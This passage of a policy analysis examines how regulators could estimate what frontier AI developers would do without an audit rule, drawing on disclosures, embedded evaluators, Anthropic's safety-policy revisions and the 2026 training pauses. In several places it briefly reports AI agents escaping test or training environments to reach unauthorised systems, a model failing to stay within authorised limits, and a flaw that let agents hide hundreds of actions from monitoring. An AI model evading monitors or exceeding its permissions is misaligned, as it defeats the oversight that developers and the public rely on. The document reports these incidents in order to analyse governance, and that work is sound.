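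The public will not see the individual reports either. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but they must first consider risks to trade secrets and security, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains. From 2027 the emergency office will publish a yearly summary with anonymised totals. An outside analyst could learn from it that there were six incidents, for example, but not whether they happened at developers with or without audits.

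### Confidential reports to government

Developers may be more candid with officials if their rivals cannot read the answers. SB 53 requires large developers to send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. As *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes, the summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Officials would otherwise know little about internal use, since a company may run a powerful model for months before releasing it.

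But the summary covers the developer's assessment of risks, and the developer need not include the safety work it plans to fund next year. California could ask developers for such plans, as NHTSA asked carmakers for theirs. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal might have given federal officials a similar way to get them.

Even a subpoena may not get developers to disclose this information. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office and would keep doing so (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the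 complaint is accurate, an attorney general could not get a full account of past incidents by subpoena, so an economist preparing a cost-benefit analysis is unlikely to get a candid account of future plans by asking.

### Anthropic's roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes more about its intentions than SB 53 requires. Since February 2026, its safety policy has provided for Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safety work it plans to do, and Risk Reports, which assess its models' dangers and the safeguards in place. A roadmap comes closer than any SB 53 document to the forecast an analyst needs, because it describes future work. However, Anthropic treats the roadmap's goals as nonbinding public targets that it may miss or revise.

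The Risk Reports describe present practice, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of them. An analyst could use these reviews to judge how well Anthropic's safeguards work now, and therefore how much harm a new rule could still prevent. The analyst would learn little from them about developers that publish nothing similar, and in the audit example a rule costs the most for the developers who do least voluntarily.

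### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, and that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems during development. An evaluator inside a company could also learn more about what it is likely to do next than one who only tests its product.

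Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI named four evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists the main arrangements.

| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; Anthropic cannot veto findings |
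| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow task; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Look for models subverting controls | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review internal tests of models' behaviour | Six weeks |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Access limited to that run |
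| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic is also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, on terms still at an early stage in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that METR's team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. OpenAI gives its evaluators narrower access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the company's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

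The main gain for a cost-benefit analyst would be a better estimate of how well current safeguards work. If Apollo found that OpenAI's monitors missed most of the models' attempts to evade control, expected harm in the baseline would be higher than OpenAI's own account suggested. But none of the announced tasks is to find out which safeguards OpenAI or Anthropic would keep if no law required them.

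The contracts are also evidence. Hosting an evaluator inside a company is a kind of voluntary audit, so an analyst must judge whether the arrangement will last. A four-month pilot supports a forecast for early 2027 but is weak evidence about 2028, when Illinois's audit duty begins. A signed five-year contract with a penalty for leaving early would be a binding plan, and much better evidence that *p* is high.

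### What the information is worth

A government can use the audit example to judge how long to wait for such evidence. Suppose *p*, the chance that voluntary audits would continue without the rule, is 0.5. Adopting the rule now is worth 1 − 1.4 × 0.5, or $0.3bn a year in expectation. If the government could first learn for certain what developers would do, it would adopt the rule only if the audits would stop. It would gain $1bn a year half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $0.5bn. Perfect information is therefore worth $0.2bn a year, before subtracting any losses from waiting.

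The value of the information depends on how unsure the government is. If *p*, the probability that the audits would have continued without the rule, is below the break-even point of 0.71, the government would adopt the rule anyway. The information then helps only by sparing it a $0.4bn loss when the audits would have continued, which is worth 0.4*p* billion dollars. Above 0.71, the government would reject the rule, and the information helps by revealing the cases in which the rule would have gained $1bn, which is worth 1 − *p* billion dollars. The value is highest at the break-even point, about $0.29bn a year, and falls to $0.04bn when *p* is 0.1.

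If the government waits a year to learn developers' plans and has no rule in the meantime, it gives up the $0.3bn it could have expected from adopting the rule at once. It then does $0.2bn a year better than it would have without the information. Ignoring discounting, the information must stay accurate for a year and a half to make up for the wait. A long contract might do so, but a developer's statement of its plans for this quarter would not.

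A government could avoid the wait by adopting the rule and the disclosure duty together, then repealing the rule if developers showed that they would keep the audits without it. But once audits are compulsory, nobody can observe which developers would have been audited anyway, a problem that also arose with reversing cameras. The government would have to rely on documents such as contracts with insurers.

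Real disclosures will also sometimes be wrong. Suppose developers' statements about whether they will continue are correct 80 per cent of the time, whether they say they will continue or stop. When developers say they will continue, *p* rises to 0.8 and the government rejects the rule. When they say they will stop, *p* falls to 0.2 and the rule is worth $0.72bn a year. The two statements are equally likely, so the average is $0.36bn, only $0.06bn more than the government could expect with no information. If the statements were correct less than about 71 per cent of the time, they would be worth nothing, because the government would adopt the rule whatever developers said.

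### When developers have a reason to mislead

These calculations assume that any mistakes are honest, but a developer that dislikes a rule has a reason to overstate its planned safety work, which makes the rule seem to add less. Suppose every developer says it will continue its audits, whatever it intends. A government that ignored these statements would adopt the rule and expect to gain $0.3bn a year. If it believed them, it would reject the rule and gain nothing, leaving it worse off than if it had never asked developers for their plans.

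Some developers might mislead in the other direction. A developer that already pays for audits may want a rule that imposes the same cost on its competitors, and could make the rule more likely to be adopted by hinting that it would otherwise stop paying for them.

Companies have manipulated self-reported baselines before. Demand-response schemes pay large electricity customers to take less power from the grid at certain times, and measure each reduction against a baseline of the customer's normal use. Rumford Paper Company's mill in Maine usually generated much of its own electricity. According to a 2013 settlement order from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, in 2007 the mill cut its own generation during the days that set its baseline and bought more power from the grid. It then returned to normal and collected payments for reductions it had not made. Rumford agreed to pay a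 $10m penalty and return about $2.8m.

Rumford inflated its baseline to get credit for a change, whereas a developer resisting a rule would understate the harm in the baseline so that the rule got less credit. In both cases, the party that gains from a distorted baseline also controls the facts behind it. The energy regulator could compare the mill's behaviour in those few days with its usual operations, yet more than five years passed between the conduct and the settlement. An analyst of frontier AI cannot measure a developer's intentions as a meter measures electricity use, and a misleading plan could influence a decision long before anyone exposed it.

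### Trade secrets and public scrutiny

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic says that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that others, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. But an analyst would want to know about computing power because it helps predict how capable the next models will be. On risk assessments more generally, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes a person familiar with past dealings as saying that what labs treat as intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to report.

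The terms on which outside evaluators can publish have already changed several times. In June METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced that it could require METR to make only narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly.

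Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters for baselines because a company's plans often exist in conversation before anyone writes them down. An evaluator might hear that a team expects to drop a safety test and be unable to report it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm information, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot. This right would at least let an analyst see where evidence is missing.

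Employees must also feel free to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

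One compromise is to give officials the full plans and publish only totals, but this works less well in an industry with few companies. If two developers commission all the voluntary audits, each can work out the other's plans from a published forecast that one will stop. If officials withhold the number to prevent this, critics cannot check the most important figure in the baseline.

### Who evaluates the evaluators

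A company that chooses its own evaluators may choose ones it expects to be lenient. Even an honest evaluator may hesitate to publish a harsh finding if it wants another contract. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they assess, but ownership is only one source of influence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the labs they assess.

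Non-profit evaluators can avoid some of this pressure by using their own money, and Anthropic has discussed pilots funded this way. They still depend on the company for access, which it can decline to renew. H.R. 9925 would require the largest developers to give a licensed organisation access, but the developers would still hire it. A public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, which would remove the developers' choice of evaluator but require a new law.

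### Making disclosures more reliable

Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Evaluators could check developers' plans in the same way. For example, a developer might claim that it will have its models audited until the end of 2028. An evaluator could not yet verify that claim, but could check whether the developer had signed a contract, set aside money and made someone responsible for the work. A plan with none of these is weak evidence of what the developer will do, even if the developer is sincere.

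Penalties would discourage outright lies. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation (McGuireWoods 2025). In the audit example, if two developers split the $0.6bn cost of the voluntary audits equally, each spends $300m a year, 300 times the maximum penalty for one false statement. A developer weighing only the money might risk lying, although a lawsuit could also damage its reputation.

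A larger penalty would not solve the problem of developers changing their minds. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that honestly planned an audit in January and cancelled it in March has not lied, but a baseline that included the audit is still wrong. The government could instead invite developers to make their plans legally binding. A developer that was sure to continue its audits would give up little by agreeing, so a refusal would suggest that it wanted to be free to stop.

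Analysts can also score old plans against what developers later did. If a developer carried out 14 of 20 dated safety plans, an analyst might begin with a 70 per cent chance that it will carry out the next one. That is just below the break-even value of 71 per cent in the audit example, and with only 20 plans the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent. A developer that knows it is being scored may publish easy plans to improve its record. Since audits cost a lot, the analyst should give most weight to how often the developer carried out expensive plans.

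## Whether developers' published plans predict what they do

Developers have published safety promises since 2023, so analysts can compare some of these promises with what the companies later did. That record can help them judge whether the persistence probability *p* is above or below 0.71, the break-even value in the audit example.

### Scores for earlier promises

In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the companies on a rubric, using public information. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The top six, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each scored at least 60 per cent. These six make up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

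The leading companies' scores fall on both sides of 0.71, but a score such as 83 per cent is the share of points a company earned on a rubric at one date, whereas *p* is the chance that a practice continues. The commitments were also often vague, so the scorers had to decide what would count as keeping them. And because the White House created no way to monitor the companies, a company that did the work without publishing anything could score as badly as one that did nothing.

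The Seoul commitments of May 2024 allow a simpler test, because they included a promise to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that about eighteen months later, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one. The other 12, or 60 per cent, had kept the promise. Publishing a document costs much less than an annual audit, so 60 per cent might seem to be the upper limit on how often companies keep expensive promises.

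But the signatories differ too much for that. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first one in September 2023, so these three companies promised in Seoul what they had largely done already. The companies that published nothing were being asked to start a practice, whereas *p* concerns whether a developer will continue one.

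The frameworks are hard to test as predictions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated all 12 for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria that cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. The scores were low, which the raters thought might be natural in such a young field. They rated what companies had written, so a high score would not show that a company follows its framework. They also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. If so, analysts could not build a track record from these commitments even after several years.

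A company could hire an outsider to check whether it follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews because it is often unclear whether developers follow theirs. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission them.

In October 2024 Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance and listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy in the first year. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without certain basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. In three cases it responded partly by changing or clarifying the policy, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

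The change may have been sensible, since Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. But a developer that misses a target and then relaxes it can comply the next year without doing any more than before. Anyone assessing whether developers keep their promises therefore needs to compare their conduct with the original promise as well as the current one.

### What replaced Anthropic's pledge to pause

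The best-documented change of plan is Anthropic's. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. That promise stayed in the policy through four versions, until 24 February 2026.

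Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list on its own.

| If AI systems could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the safeguards it already has | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
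| Help expert-backed teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and alert policymakers to the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work from inside a company or government | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
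| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test models' alignment, improve its search for weaknesses and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users nor company insiders could use the systems for catastrophic harm, and that the systems are unlikely to cause it themselves |

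Anthropic's own plan mostly lists activities, while its recommendations describe results. An analyst can check whether Anthropic keeps logs or publishes a report, but a baseline also requires a separate estimate of how much harm those activities prevent. Under the old pledge, the analyst could at least have assumed that Anthropic would not release a model it considered inadequately protected. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, defined by how far ahead it is and how careful its rivals are.

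Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It had also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that no company might be able to achieve alone some of the protection that later levels would have required. RAND had concluded that its highest standard for protecting model weights, aimed at the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

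Critics thought the change had a major downside. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

Anthropic says it met the safeguards required for its models in 2025 at reasonable cost, and that it restructured the policy before reaching the levels where the requirements might have become unaffordable or impossible to meet. Both accounts therefore support the view that the pledge to pause lasted while the required safeguards were affordable, and that Anthropic withdrew it before having to choose between safeguards and its next model. Nobody can know what Anthropic would have done if the pledge had still applied. For a baseline, a developer's record of keeping a promise is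 weak evidence that it will still do so when that becomes much more expensive.

Some of the remaining commitments are firm, but these are mostly procedural. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and to having a third party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It also promises to publish any new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. If Anthropic departs from a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it will generally disclose this in the next report, which could be six months away.

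Anthropic's policy is still more of a lower bound on what the company intends to do than a forecast. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in circumstances other than those the policy specifies, and in the July version it wrote that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. An analyst who read only the binding parts would have predicted less restraint than Anthropic later showed.

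### The goals Anthropic has met

Anthropic promises to publicly grade its progress on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. By 2 April 2026 it had met two of them, launching security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for running the projects.

A third, more demanding goal, set in February, gave Anthropic until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways round the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties run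 between April and September. It had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed.

Meeting three goals is a good start, but it doesn't show that Anthropic meets all its goals. Goals finished early count as successes at once, while a goal that is going badly doesn't count as a failure until its deadline. Anthropic also chose the goals and judged the results itself. An analyst should wait until the deadlines for a whole set of goals have passed, then calculate the share Anthropic met.

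Anthropic has also kept its reporting schedule, publishing its first Risk Report in February and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. It has done more outside review than it promised. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and has important information removed. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet meet that test, but METR has reviewed several of its reports.

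Anthropic was also quick to bring in embedded evaluators. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them in an essay on 12 September. METR's staff started work within five weeks. But a cost-benefit analysis of an audit rule requires a forecast of what developers would do over years.

### The pauses of 2026

Between August and November, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped or delayed planned work. Most of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents got out of test or training environments and reached systems they were not authorised to use.

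In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned run was still on hold afterwards. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. A reader of the framework could have guessed that such a finding might interrupt OpenAI's work, but not when or for how long.

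Anthropic made a similar decision that month. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The evaluations had themselves become a source of risk, so halting them was a precaution, but an analyst who measured safety by the number of tests would have recorded it as a decline in safety.

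OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, a delay twice as long as the pause. Someone who wrote a baseline on 15 October from OpenAI's public statements would have assumed that training was still paused, two weeks after it had resumed.

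OpenAI also changed a product plan. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. A forecast based on OpenAI's release schedule would have put a more capable model in public use that autumn and so overstated the risk from public use.

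In November Anthropic reportedly went further and activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish item written by AI, attributes this to a Financial Times report. Better evidence comes from *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, in which Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

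The pause covers release, not all development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the industry to slow down but still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop developing AI. Including the pause in a baseline would lower the expected harm from customers misusing new models, but it might not reduce the harm a model could cause inside Anthropic, where employees can use it before release.

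Amodei describes Anthropic's recent voluntary actions as first steps towards principles he wants to see in legislation, steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, an analyst has only its description of current practice and its stated hope, with a few days of conduct to judge them by.

### Errors in both directions

If developers always did less than they promised, analysts could correct for it. For example, if developers carried out 80 per cent of their planned safety work every year, an analyst could multiply each new plan by 0.8 and get a reasonable forecast. Statisticians call this consistent error bias. Variance is the scatter of results around their average.

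In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its main written promise. It then withheld its Mythos model in April, suspended some training in August and paused general releases in November. OpenAI planned to train and release models on a schedule but repeatedly held back that year. No single multiplier would have corrected these forecasts, because developers sometimes promised more safety than they were prepared to guarantee and sometimes predicted less than they delivered.

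An analyst who overestimates *p* for one developer and underestimates it for another may still reach the right decision, because the rule's expected net benefit in the audit example depends only on the average value of *p*. This works if the errors are unrelated to how much harm is at stake. In 2026 they probably were related, since developers held back mostly after something had gone wrong. A developer that stops training after a public incident shows that it reacts to visible danger. This is much weaker evidence of whether it would pay for a routine audit in a quiet year, when the audit might be the only way to discover a problem.

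The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year. In the audit example, if every developer had paused for that long and all harm had stopped in the meantime, the pauses would have prevented about $0.7bn of the $10bn in expected harm, compared with $4bn for universal audits. The actual effect would be smaller, because a training pause does not stop harm from models already in use. Pauses may have a larger effect through the safeguards that developers build during them.

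But those safeguards may not work as planned. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this. A study of kept promises would count such a case as a success because the developer monitored its models as planned, but the monitoring prevents less harm than analysts would assume in a baseline.

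The public record probably overstates developers' restraint too. A company has much more reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety than that it cut a test to meet a deadline. Outsiders tend to learn about cut tests later, if at all, from employees, reviewers or lawsuits. The publicly known unplanned changes of 2026 are therefore not a fair sample of all the unplanned changes developers made that year.

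### Plans and rules compared

A baseline for a rule has to remain roughly right until the rule takes effect and for as long as it is in force. Developers' plans change much faster than governments make rules. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The eight replaced versions lasted between 27 and 392 days, with a median of about six weeks. Anthropic published seven of the nine in the eighteen months to July 2026. Eighteen months is also the shortest time after enactment in which the adequacy assessments in H.R. 9925 could take effect.

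Counting versions exaggerates the instability, because many changes were small. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. A document could also be very stable only because its developer has neglected to update it. How long a particular promise lasts is a more useful measure. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months, about 20 times as long as the median version.

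Even 29 months is short compared with the time many federal rules take. NHTSA proposed its reversing-camera rule in 2010, finalized it in 2014 and required full compliance in 2018. A regulator can update the baseline until the rule is final, as NHTSA did, but after that it has to rely on its forecast. State legislatures can be quicker. California's SB 53 took effect about fifteen months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but Anthropic released three new versions of its policy in that time.

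The last column shows the highest yearly chance of dropping voluntary audits at which a developer would still have a 71 per cent chance of keeping them until a rule takes effect. The calculation assumes that this yearly chance stays the same however long the developer has kept its audits.

| Rule | Time from final decision to effect | Highest yearly chance of dropping audits |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9925's adequacy assessments | 18 months at least | 20% |
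| Reversing cameras | 4 years | 8% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 5 years | 7% |

If the yearly chance is higher than this, *p* falls below the break-even value before the rule begins and keeps falling while the rule is in force. Few voluntary practices in frontier AI are old enough for anyone to show that the yearly chance of losing them is below 8 per cent. Two years without interruption are consistent with a yearly chance of zero, but also with 30 per cent, since about half of practices with that risk would last two years.

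This weakly favours the audit rule, since it shows that an analyst can't safely assume voluntary audits will last. It doesn't show that they are likely to stop. Developers may also become less likely to drop a practice over time, as staff come to depend on it and customers come to expect it. And a government can reduce how far ahead the analyst has to forecast by bringing a rule into force sooner or by revising it when developers' conduct changes.

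### What is stable enough to include

Some practices have continued despite the changes of plan. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It kept these safeguards when it rewrote its plan in 2026, and was still testing the filters against outside attackers in September 2026. It says that it could afford the safeguards and that some other companies have adopted similar filters. An analyst could reasonably include these safeguards in the baseline for Anthropic and for any other developer with a comparable record.

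The exact security standard has been less stable. In the month it introduced these safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats in question did not call for such protection. The baseline can therefore include filters and basic security against theft, but it should not automatically include every protection in an earlier version of the policy.

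Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also kept publishing safety frameworks. SB 53 now requires large developers to do this, so it belongs in the baseline as a legal requirement, and its value as a voluntary practice no longer affects the result.

Anthropic's promise of outside compliance reviews is the developer commitment most relevant to an audit rule. Anthropic had made it by May 2025 and repeated it in the February and July 2026 versions of its policy, even though it dropped its pledge to pause. The reviews cover only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, which is close to the yearly compliance audit in H.R. 9925. An analyst who can confirm that the reviews take place could include them in the baseline, which would reduce the benefit credited to a compliance audit of Anthropic but should not reduce the benefit credited to an assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate.

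Promises about what a developer will do at a future level of capability are a poor basis for a baseline. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. It had revised the threshold four times by July 2026, when it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A forecast that safeguards would become stricter once models crossed the 2024 threshold would have relied on a definition that was no longer in use.

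Release dates and pauses are even less stable. An analyst can model how often delays and pauses happen, for instance by assuming that a developer delays some share of its major models, and then test a higher and a lower share. A few months of decisions at two companies are too little evidence for a precise figure, but leaving restraint out would mean assuming that it never happens.

It is harder to decide whether a baseline should include OpenAI's expanded monitoring. In August, OpenAI extended the monitoring to more of the work in which its models use tools, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. It estimated that this adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The expense shows that OpenAI takes the risk seriously, but the company would also save a lot by monitoring less later. An analyst could run one baseline in which the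 monitoring continues and another in which OpenAI cuts it back as concern about the summer's incidents fades.

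## Whether expected rules and rivals' conduct change the baseline

Most of this record dates from when California or Congress was considering rules for frontier AI, so it shows what developers do when they think a rule may be coming. A baseline has to describe what they would do if the government decided against the rule, and some might then do less.

### Acting to prevent a rule

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) studies this problem in pollution control. It treats voluntary action as a way for firms to head off regulation. People who want a rule must spend time and money campaigning for it, so if firms clean up enough on their own, the rule would add too little to be worth the campaign.

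Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict pollution rule would be worth $50m to the people living near a group of factories, and that a successful campaign for it would cost them $20m. They would campaign, for a net gain of $30m. But if the factories voluntarily made cuts worth a little over $30m to the residents, the rule would add less than $20m, and the residents would not campaign. Now suppose that a government hostile to regulation takes office and a successful campaign would cost $45m. Cuts worth just over $5m would then be enough to deter it, and on this theory the factories would have no reason to continue the other cuts.

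Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that American firms reduced toxic releases more where membership was higher. That fits the theory, but members may also put pressure on firms as customers and neighbours, and that pressure would continue without the threat.

Dawson and Segerson (2008), in the later paper *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that faces a tax unless its firms jointly meet a target. They found that some firms may do enough for the whole industry to avoid the tax while the others do nothing. If a few frontier developers are taking precautions that protect the whole industry from a rule, those precautions depend on the threat of an industry-wide rule.

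A developer that adopts safety measures to prevent a rule can look just like one that adopts them to prepare for it. If the government postpones its decision, the two may act differently, because the developer preparing to comply can save money by waiting, while the other has to keep its measures in place to prevent the rule. If the government rejects the rule, neither has that reason to continue. EPA's test for over-compliance includes a voluntary practice in the baseline only if it would continue without the new rule, so it excludes both developers' measures.

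The kind of precaution a developer chooses is a clue to how long it will last. EPA notes that firms unsure about the future may avoid investments they can't undo, even when such an investment would probably be the cheapest way to comply. They are also more likely to choose easily reversible measures if they think a regulation may be loosened. Similarly, a developer that doubts a rule will ever arrive might hire an auditor for one year and put off building permanent systems for auditors to use, so precautions taken under threat of regulation may be the easiest to drop.

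### What happens after a rejection

In the audit example, suppose the voluntary audits have a 90 per cent chance of continuing while the rule is pending, but only a 60 per cent chance once the government has rejected it. An analyst who projects present conduct forward uses 0.9 and gets the expected net benefit calculated earlier, −$0.26bn a year. With 0.6, the same formula gives 1 − 1.4 × 0.6, or +$0.16bn a year.

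The second figure, 0.6, is the right one, however good the evidence for 0.9. The government is choosing between adopting the rule and rejecting it, and the rule would no longer be pending in either case.

The threat of the rule reduces the combined cost of harm and audits more than the rule itself does. The total is $9bn a year with the rule and an expected $9.16bn if the government rejects it, but only $8.74bn while the rule is pending, because most developers for whom audits are cheap have them and the others avoid the expense. Maxwell and colleagues likewise found conditions under which voluntary action leaves both firms and the public better off. But a government could not sustain this result by keeping the rule pending forever, since developers would eventually stop expecting it to take effect.

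An average of 0.6 can hide large differences between developers. Suppose that two developers of equal size commission the voluntary audits. The first does so because its insurer insists, and has a 90 per cent chance of continuing whatever the government does. The second does so to avoid a rule, and its chance of continuing falls from 90 per cent to 30 per cent if the government drops the threat of one. Each developer's audits prevent $1bn of harm a year at a cost of $0.3bn, a gain of $0.7bn. Making the audits compulsory would have an expected gain of $0.07bn from the first developer and $0.49bn from the second, and an expected loss of $0.4bn on the developers that have no audits now. The total is again $0.16bn, but a rule that bound only the second developer would gain $0.49bn.

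Rejecting one proposal does not always end the threat of regulation. California passed SB 53 a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A developer that kept its safeguards in between may still have expected a state law, so its conduct is poor evidence of what it would do without the prospect of one.

Suppose that *p* is 0.9 if developers still expect some rule after the rejection and 0.6 if they do not, and let *q* be the chance that they do. The overall *p* is then 0.6 + 0.3*q*, which reaches the break-even value of 0.71 when *q* is about 0.38. If *q* is higher than that, the audit rule's expected costs exceed its benefits. A federal law that barred states from creating new duties would lower *q*, because fewer legislatures could then impose a rule.

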